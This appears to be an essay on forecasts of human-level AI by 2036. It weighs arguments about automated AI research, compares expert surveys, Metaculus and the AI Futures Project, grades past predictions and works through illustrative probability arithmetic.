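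None of this evidence measures the returns to research. The pace of Anthropic's progress could double because its AI became more useful, and then stay at the new level. Part of the recent speed-up came from using far more AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who used AI most. Their use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to such agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share had reached even 1%, another 100-fold increase would take all of the company's research compute.

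### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about the strength of this feedback in a podcast discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AI would achieve something like ten years of progress in six months with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real data. Kokotajlo thought this was more than 50% likely.

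Any such estimate combines judgements about when AI will do all the research and what happens next. To take invented numbers, someone who gives full automation within three years a 75% chance, and strong feedback after it a 70% chance, multiplies the two and gets 53%. Someone who puts the same two chances at 40% and 35% gets 14%. Two moderate disagreements are therefore enough to separate Erdil's estimate from Kokotajlo's.

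Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will take over the whole research process in 2027. He expects progress to speed up a lot after that, though he is less sure of this. Current models learn much less from each example than people do, but he expects automated researchers to fix such weaknesses fairly quickly.

Erdil replies that the evidence isn't good enough to justify high confidence that the feedback would continue for many orders of magnitude. His estimate is close to the estimates people gave before the recent acceleration. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

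A shortage of compute for experiments is one reason to share his doubts. Researchers have to test a new method to find out whether it works, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally to research, so that effort is proportional to the square root of each. If the chips available for experiments stay fixed and better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 41%. The returns would then have to exceed 2, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate, and few published estimates are that high.

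The assumption is too strict if better methods also make experiments cheaper, or if good researchers can learn more from each one. Economists have tried to use changes in the prices of thinking and experiments to measure how well more of the first can replace the second, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the results inconclusive. It proposes that companies randomly vary how much researcher time and compute each team gets, which would be expensive, or at least ask managers how much more they could do with twice as much of either.

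Data could be a limit too. Much past progress came from filtering web text more carefully, which researchers can't repeat indefinitely. They may be able to keep improving the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning for much longer, and AI could build many of those tasks itself. But an AI that gets better at writing fast, testable code might get better at little else. Research tools and benchmark scores would then improve together while the AI remained poor at work that needs judgement.

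In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligent AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that models might do very well at everything people can put into a benchmark or training task and still generalise poorly to the real world, though he considered this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, thought that whatever a model does worst might keep slowing down the rest of the work. A model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive. He also said that people often call a new model AGI and start to find it stupid after a month or so, and he didn't know how many more times this would happen.

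Erdil's doubts about fixed resources fit the published estimates of returns better than Kokotajlo's confidence does, and Kokotajlo's expectation of early automation fits the recent trend at Anthropic. Erdil asks about progress with fixed resources, but companies will have many more chips over the next three years. With compute growing rapidly, progress could be very fast even if returns are somewhat below 1 and the self-sustaining feedback he doubts never happens.

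### Patel's argument from mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2024 a leading model could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

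Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks the weakness matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, and often value a proof for the theory it leads to, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, and will use one that nobody understands.

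Patel also argues that enormous persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields made AI good at proofs, and that AI research rewards the same abilities. His example is the Transformer. Several of its ingredients were known before the 2017 paper that introduced it, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. An AI that tried thousands of combinations of known ideas might find many such improvements.

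In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel responds to a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like this progress. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly every task, and he expects automated research to produce a similar improvement in a single year. AI would therefore need to be very good at only one narrow job, AI research, to become good at the rest.

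Cindy Wu, another critic, objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure. Researchers have to turn vague goals into tests that a model can't cheat on, and Patel had assumed that AI would do this too. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss, the number of open mathematical problems a model solves and how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. Improvements in learning methods also tend to spread to other tasks. The Transformer, for example, was designed for translation but also worked for writing and images. He and Jerry Han had also found that public training datasets improved mostly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which is work for AI researchers rather than experts in law or medicine.

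Patel answers the first objection better than the second. Loss is easy to measure, but models with equal loss have differed by 18 points or more on capabilities indexes. Mastering an unfamiliar game is a better test of learning, but a good score wouldn't show that a model could run a hospital department.

The comparison with mathematics also leaves out how much computation it takes to check an idea. A computer can verify a finished proof with little computation, so an AI can make thousands of failed attempts. Testing a training method takes at least a small training run, and some methods show their full advantage only in large ones. AI researchers may therefore run short of compute long before they run short of ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI will speed up research most where results take little compute to check, such as making finished models run more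 efficiently, and less in the design of new networks, the category that includes Patel's own example, the Transformer.

### What the feedback adds by 2036

The worked example from the forecasting models can show how much this dispute matters. In it, effective compute grows by four orders of magnitude by the end of 2030, then by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Suppose that 0.2 of those 0.5 orders come from more compute and 0.3 from better methods.

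Suppose that AI takes over all AI research at the end of 2030. At first, methods improve at a rate that would double efficiency in three months, and the formula above determines how that rate changes. Compute for research keeps growing by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. With returns of 1.3, the formula would give infinite efficiency in about 14 months, so the example caps further improvement in methods at six orders of magnitude. All of these settings are invented.

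| Research feedback | Growth by end of 2036 | Probability if the requirement is 2 to 12 orders | Probability if the requirement is 5 to 20 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 7.0 orders | 50% | 13% |
| On, returns of 0.7 | 8.9 orders | 69% | 26% |
| On, returns of 1.3 | 11.2 orders | 92% | 41% |

Even with explosive feedback, the sceptic's probability stays below 50%, because he thinks human-level AI may need far more effective compute than the six extra orders of magnitude provide. He should probably revise that view if AI takes over AI research in 2030, since a system that can do one difficult intellectual job completely is unlikely to be 16 orders of magnitude away from doing the others. Later automation would also lower the first forecaster's estimate. With returns of 0.7 and automation at the end of 2034 instead of 2030, growth by 2036 would be 8.0 orders of magnitude, and his probability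 would be 60% instead of 69%.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the feedback twice. If AI already accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, recent trends in benchmark scores and time horizons include some of AI's effect on research. A forecaster who extends the latest time-horizon trend to 2036 and then adds a separate boost for automated research may count part of that effect twice. She could instead start from the slower trend before October 2025 and add the feedback, or extend the recent trend and add only the acceleration she expects beyond it.

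The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo affects the estimate for 2036 less than the estimate for 2029. Suppose human-level AI has a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 if strong feedback begins within three years, and a 40% chance otherwise. A forecaster who gives the feedback a 15% chance, in the middle of Erdil's range, gets 48%. With a 55% chance, in line with Kokotajlo's view, she gets 70%. Suppose also that human-level AI could arrive by the end of 2029 only through strong feedback, which would again give it a 95% chance. Her probabilities for that date would then be 14% and 52%. The gap is 38 percentage points for 2029 but 22 for 2036, because slower progress has seven more years to produce human-level AI.

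## What experts now say and how past forecasts have fared

Forecasters put the probability of human-level AI by the end of 2036 anywhere from under 10% to over 90%, depending on who they are and which milestone they mean. AI researchers as a group give some of the lower probabilities. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the probability rises evenly between those years, it reaches 28% in 2036.

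The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered more recently, in April and May 2026, and used a definition closer to human-level AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The overall probability is 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%) and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. A smooth curve through these figures gives about 15% by 2036. The panel's superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

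Users of the public forecasting website Metaculus are far more confident. In October 2025, their median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was June 2033. By July 2026 it had moved to November 2030, with a 75% chance of arrival by October 2036. According to Longterm Wiki, a system must hold a conversation that judges can't tell from a person's, show skill with a robot and score highly on two benchmarks to qualify. But a system might do all of that and still be too poor an agent to replace an office worker.

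The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median arrival date for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, as Lifland and colleagues reported. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance for 2070. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

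Shane Legg puts the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 at a provisional 65%, Digg reported in November 2026. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. Ege Erdil, who has long been one of the more sceptical forecasters, now gives 2040 as his date for full automation.

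| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Central date | Chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every task | 2047 | About 28% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | Just under 10% |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, at a professional standard | 2050, if before 2100 | About 15% |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Conversation, robotics and two benchmarks | November 2030 | 75% |
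| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | About 70% |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Over 90% |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About the end of 2027 | At least 35–65% |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | At least 65% |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognition | 2028–2029 | Not given |
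| Erdil | 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Under 50%, if 2040 is his median |

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will match the top human experts, which is harder than outperforming a 90th-percentile professional, the milestone LEAP's experts forecast. Yet it gives its milestone a higher probability by the end of 2027 than LEAP's experts give theirs by the end of 2036, so the different definitions can't explain the gap between the forecasts.

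Timing explains a little more. LEAP's panelists answered before METR's autumn report on the acceleration at Anthropic, which surprised even the AI Futures Project. Three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's findings implied was less than 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the project's model. His median for the Automated Coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Forecasters may therefore no longer believe a forecast they made only half a year ago.

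### How wording moves the answer by decades

Grace and colleagues also asked about occupations, and the answers gave a 10% chance of full automation by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. These dates are ten and 69 years later than the ones for tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks. The wording of the question therefore affects the distant dates most, but it still lowers the chance by 2036 from 28% for tasks to just under 10% for occupations.

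In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date to the time businesses need to adopt the technology. But survey respondents were asked when it would become feasible to fully automate occupations, so adoption time explains the gap only if they misread the question. Sarma and colleagues also note that framing can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

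When a survey repeats a question, the change in the answers is more informative than the dates themselves, because any constant bias from the wording cancels out. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median moved from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. Metaculus users moved in the same direction. Comparing different surveys is less useful because they ask different people different questions. An older poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, but comparing these figures with the 2023 survey doesn't show that experts learned nothing in the intervening decade.

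LEAP has had wording problems too. In another question, panelists considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. Panelists who expected much less progress had no suitable option, so the results can't show how common that view was.

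A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* also pointed out that the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, and a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A panelist could be sure that 30% of her colleagues would choose the rapid scenario and also that it wouldn't win. The institute had agreed to correct its related error of reporting the figures as the chance of each scenario occurring, when panelists had only judged which would fit best. This objection doesn't affect the 80% or the median of 2050, because LEAP's AGI question does ask for a probability.

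### Why forecasters still differ

Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who then both worked at Epoch AI, disagreed in this way on a 2025 Epoch podcast. Each estimated when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. They thought Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected such changes in about a third of the time that Barnett did.

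A threefold difference in the median forecast greatly changes the probability of human-level AI within ten years. On a log-normal curve with the wide spread used earlier, medians of 4, 12 and 36 years give probabilities of 82%, 43% and 10%.

Rapid economic growth is a different milestone from human-level AI, because obstacles to deployment can delay or prevent it. Barnett was 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would make the economy grow by 30% a year. At 75%, the chance of such growth can't reach 50% until the chance of the AI reaches 67%. With a median of 12 years for the AI and the same wide spread, that takes about 18 years. Barnett's own forecast for 30% growth was around 20 years. Someone who quotes a growth forecast as a forecast of AI's abilities would therefore put the date several years too late.

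A larger part of the disagreement concerns how much ability is missing, and therefore how much compute human-level AI requires. Erdil thought people had inferred too much from AI's progress in mathematics and programming competitions, because few jobs depend on such skills. Far more depend on what he called agency, which includes carrying out a long plan and adapting it when something goes wrong. His example was a Claude model that took about 72 hours to find its way out of a cave in a Pokémon game, even though it could have told a human player how to do it.

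Erdil suspects that this kind of competence is hard, though it looks easy because nearly everyone has it. Abilities that vary little between people, he argues, are probably ones that evolution has refined. By contrast, evolution presumably never selected for chess, so people differ enormously at it and machines could overtake them all. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times as much compute, counting software improvements as extra compute, to get from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. A forecaster who accepts this argument will think that AI needs far more compute to match people at ordinary work than its exam results suggest.

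Erdil added that agency, unlike mathematics, showed no clear trend to extrapolate. That was a fair point in early 2025, but scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen steeply, which weakens it, at least for self-contained projects.

Forecasters also disagree about research feedback, as the very different odds from Erdil and Kokotajlo show. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the important dispute is about the step from AI that can do AI research to AI that matches top experts at everything (Top-Expert-Dominating AI). People who expect a long wait usually think that step needs data from other fields, and METR's findings at Anthropic concern only AI research. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of taking over AI research in 2027. A forecaster who gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance before 2028 must then think it has a 71% chance of following within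 months. A forecaster who accepts all of METR's findings but gives that step a 20% chance gets 14%.

Finally, forecasters differ in how much weight they give to historical base rates. Before Erdil studied AI, he might have put growth of 30% a year about 200 years away, because nothing like it had ever happened. Barnett's starting point was the late 21st century. A forecaster who gives 70% weight to Davidson's 8% and 30% to a model that puts the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at 50% gets 21%.

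Erdil's predicted dates kept getting earlier, so Barnett asked him whether he should "update all the way". This is a good question, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his dates often enough to detect a bias. He considered his mistake about AI companies' revenue more important than his mistake about mathematics, because revenue reflects what people will pay for.

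Several moderate disagreements can together produce the whole range of forecasts. Suppose a sceptic disagrees with an optimist about the definition of human-level AI, the compute requirement, research feedback, deployment and base rates, and each disagreement halves the odds. If the optimist's odds are 3 to 1, or 75%, the sceptic's are 3 to 32, or about 9%.

### How past forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2036, but many forecasts of intermediate results can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

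| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, who was more bullish than most | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
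| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

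The worst miss was in mathematics. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered the latest of the four surveys Grace has led, in December 2024. Their median implied a wait of about 29 years, but the actual wait was less than two. Todd also did badly, giving only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

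Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, but when scores are low and progress is exponential, it is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Todd's review is limited as evidence because he chose the questions and scored himself. Most of the big misses were in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. The misses also aren't independent, because one unexpected change in the pace of progress would have made nearly all of those forecasts wrong. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. He may have overestimated revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

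Forecasting test scores or revenue is different from forecasting human-level AI. Suppose that in early 2025 someone expected human-level AI in 2050, after 25 years of progress at what she considered a normal pace. She then saw three years' worth of progress in 18 months, which left 22 years' worth. If progress returns to her normal pace, her date moves only to mid-2048. If it stays twice as fast, her date moves to mid-2037. If she thinks the tests miss the abilities that matter, she may not move it at all. Todd's results show that she underestimated the recent pace, but not which of these three answers is right.

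AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 bold predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four failed. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

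A tally of the most prominent predictions is biased towards those most likely to fail. It also counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, just like one that is off by decades. Todd's rule for company leaders allows for such delays, so the two records are compatible. Famous people who predicted short timelines have often been too early, while large panels have expected AI's next capabilities later than they arrived.

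*AI 2027* can be graded more finely because it predicted many quantities along with their dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and by August their range was 70–90%. In the original review, the median pace was 84% when they counted each prediction separately instead of grouping them by category. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rapid advance from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. That advance is the part of the scenario that matters most for human-level AI, and its predicted date hasn't yet arrived.

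### Incentives and selection

Company leaders have an incentive to predict that AGI will arrive early, because such predictions attract investors and staff. They also see unreleased models and internal research that outsiders don't. How much their forecasts should change a listener's estimate depends on how likely they would be to make the same forecasts if progress were disappointing. Suppose a leader has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The announcement then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises a listener's estimate from 40% to 50%. If the leader would make the announcement either way, it shouldn't change the listener's estimate.

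Staff have less to gain from hype than founders do, and some have argued against their employers' commercial interest. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible. Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan signed. Such a request is unlikely to be purely a way to sell a product, though a warning that AI may become too powerful can also impress investors. The signatories are the employees worried enough to sign, so their number doesn't show what the typical employee expects.

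People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to become safety researchers, and an early date makes their work seem more urgent. Safety researchers' average forecast would therefore be early even if each of them reasoned honestly. Sceptics also have reputations to protect, and some have spent careers on methods that language models displaced. Surveys of AI researchers reduce this selection effect but don't remove it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they invited responded at similar rates. However, researchers' expertise in building AI doesn't necessarily make them good at forecasting it, as the answer about mathematics shows.

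These motives are reasons to check an argument more carefully, but they aren't evidence that it is wrong. A record of dated predictions is better evidence about a forecaster than a guess about her motives. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field still has too few settled forecasts to show how well calibrated its methods are.

### Combining the forecasts

A simple average of the percentages in the table above would mix milestones as different as programming and all physical work. A reader can do better by adjusting each forecast to the same definition, date and conditions before averaging. The example below does this for AI that meets LEAP's performance and cost standards by the end of 2036. The adjustments are invented, and so is the AI Futures Project's starting figure, which extends its forecast for 2027.

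| Forecast | Before | Reason to adjust | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 15% | They answered before METR's report, and their date waits for the panel to agree | 25% |
| Metaculus users | 75% | Their milestone covers much less office work | 55% |
| AI Futures Project | 80% | It assumes no deliberate slowdown | 72% |

The last adjustment allows a 20% chance of a slowdown that would halve the probability: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. With equal weights, the three adjusted forecasts average 51%. Giving the broad panel half the weight lowers the average to 44%, while giving the AI Futures Project half the weight raises it to 56%. Other adjustments would also be reasonable. For example, raising LEAP's figure to 20% instead of 25% would lower each average by a point or two.

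Averaging works best when forecasters make independent mistakes, and these forecasters don't. Metaculus users can read the AI Futures Project's articles, and many people changed their forecasts in November 2026 because of the same METR report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many of them were reacting to things the companies had been saying for months. He also worries that some overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. If METR's estimate turned out to be too high, all of these forecasts would be too early, and an average of 20 of them would be little better than one.

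An average also hides the disagreement behind it. Someone who puts the chance of human-level AI within ten years at 51% might think each year is about equally likely to bring it. Or they might see an even chance that AI research will soon be automated and lead to human-level AI by 2029, and almost no chance of it before 2037 otherwise. In the second case, a few uneventful years should lower their estimate sharply. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several plausible scenarios instead of relying on one date. Mowshowitz similarly warns against plans that would fail if AI advanced very quickly in 2027 and plans that would fail if it didn't.
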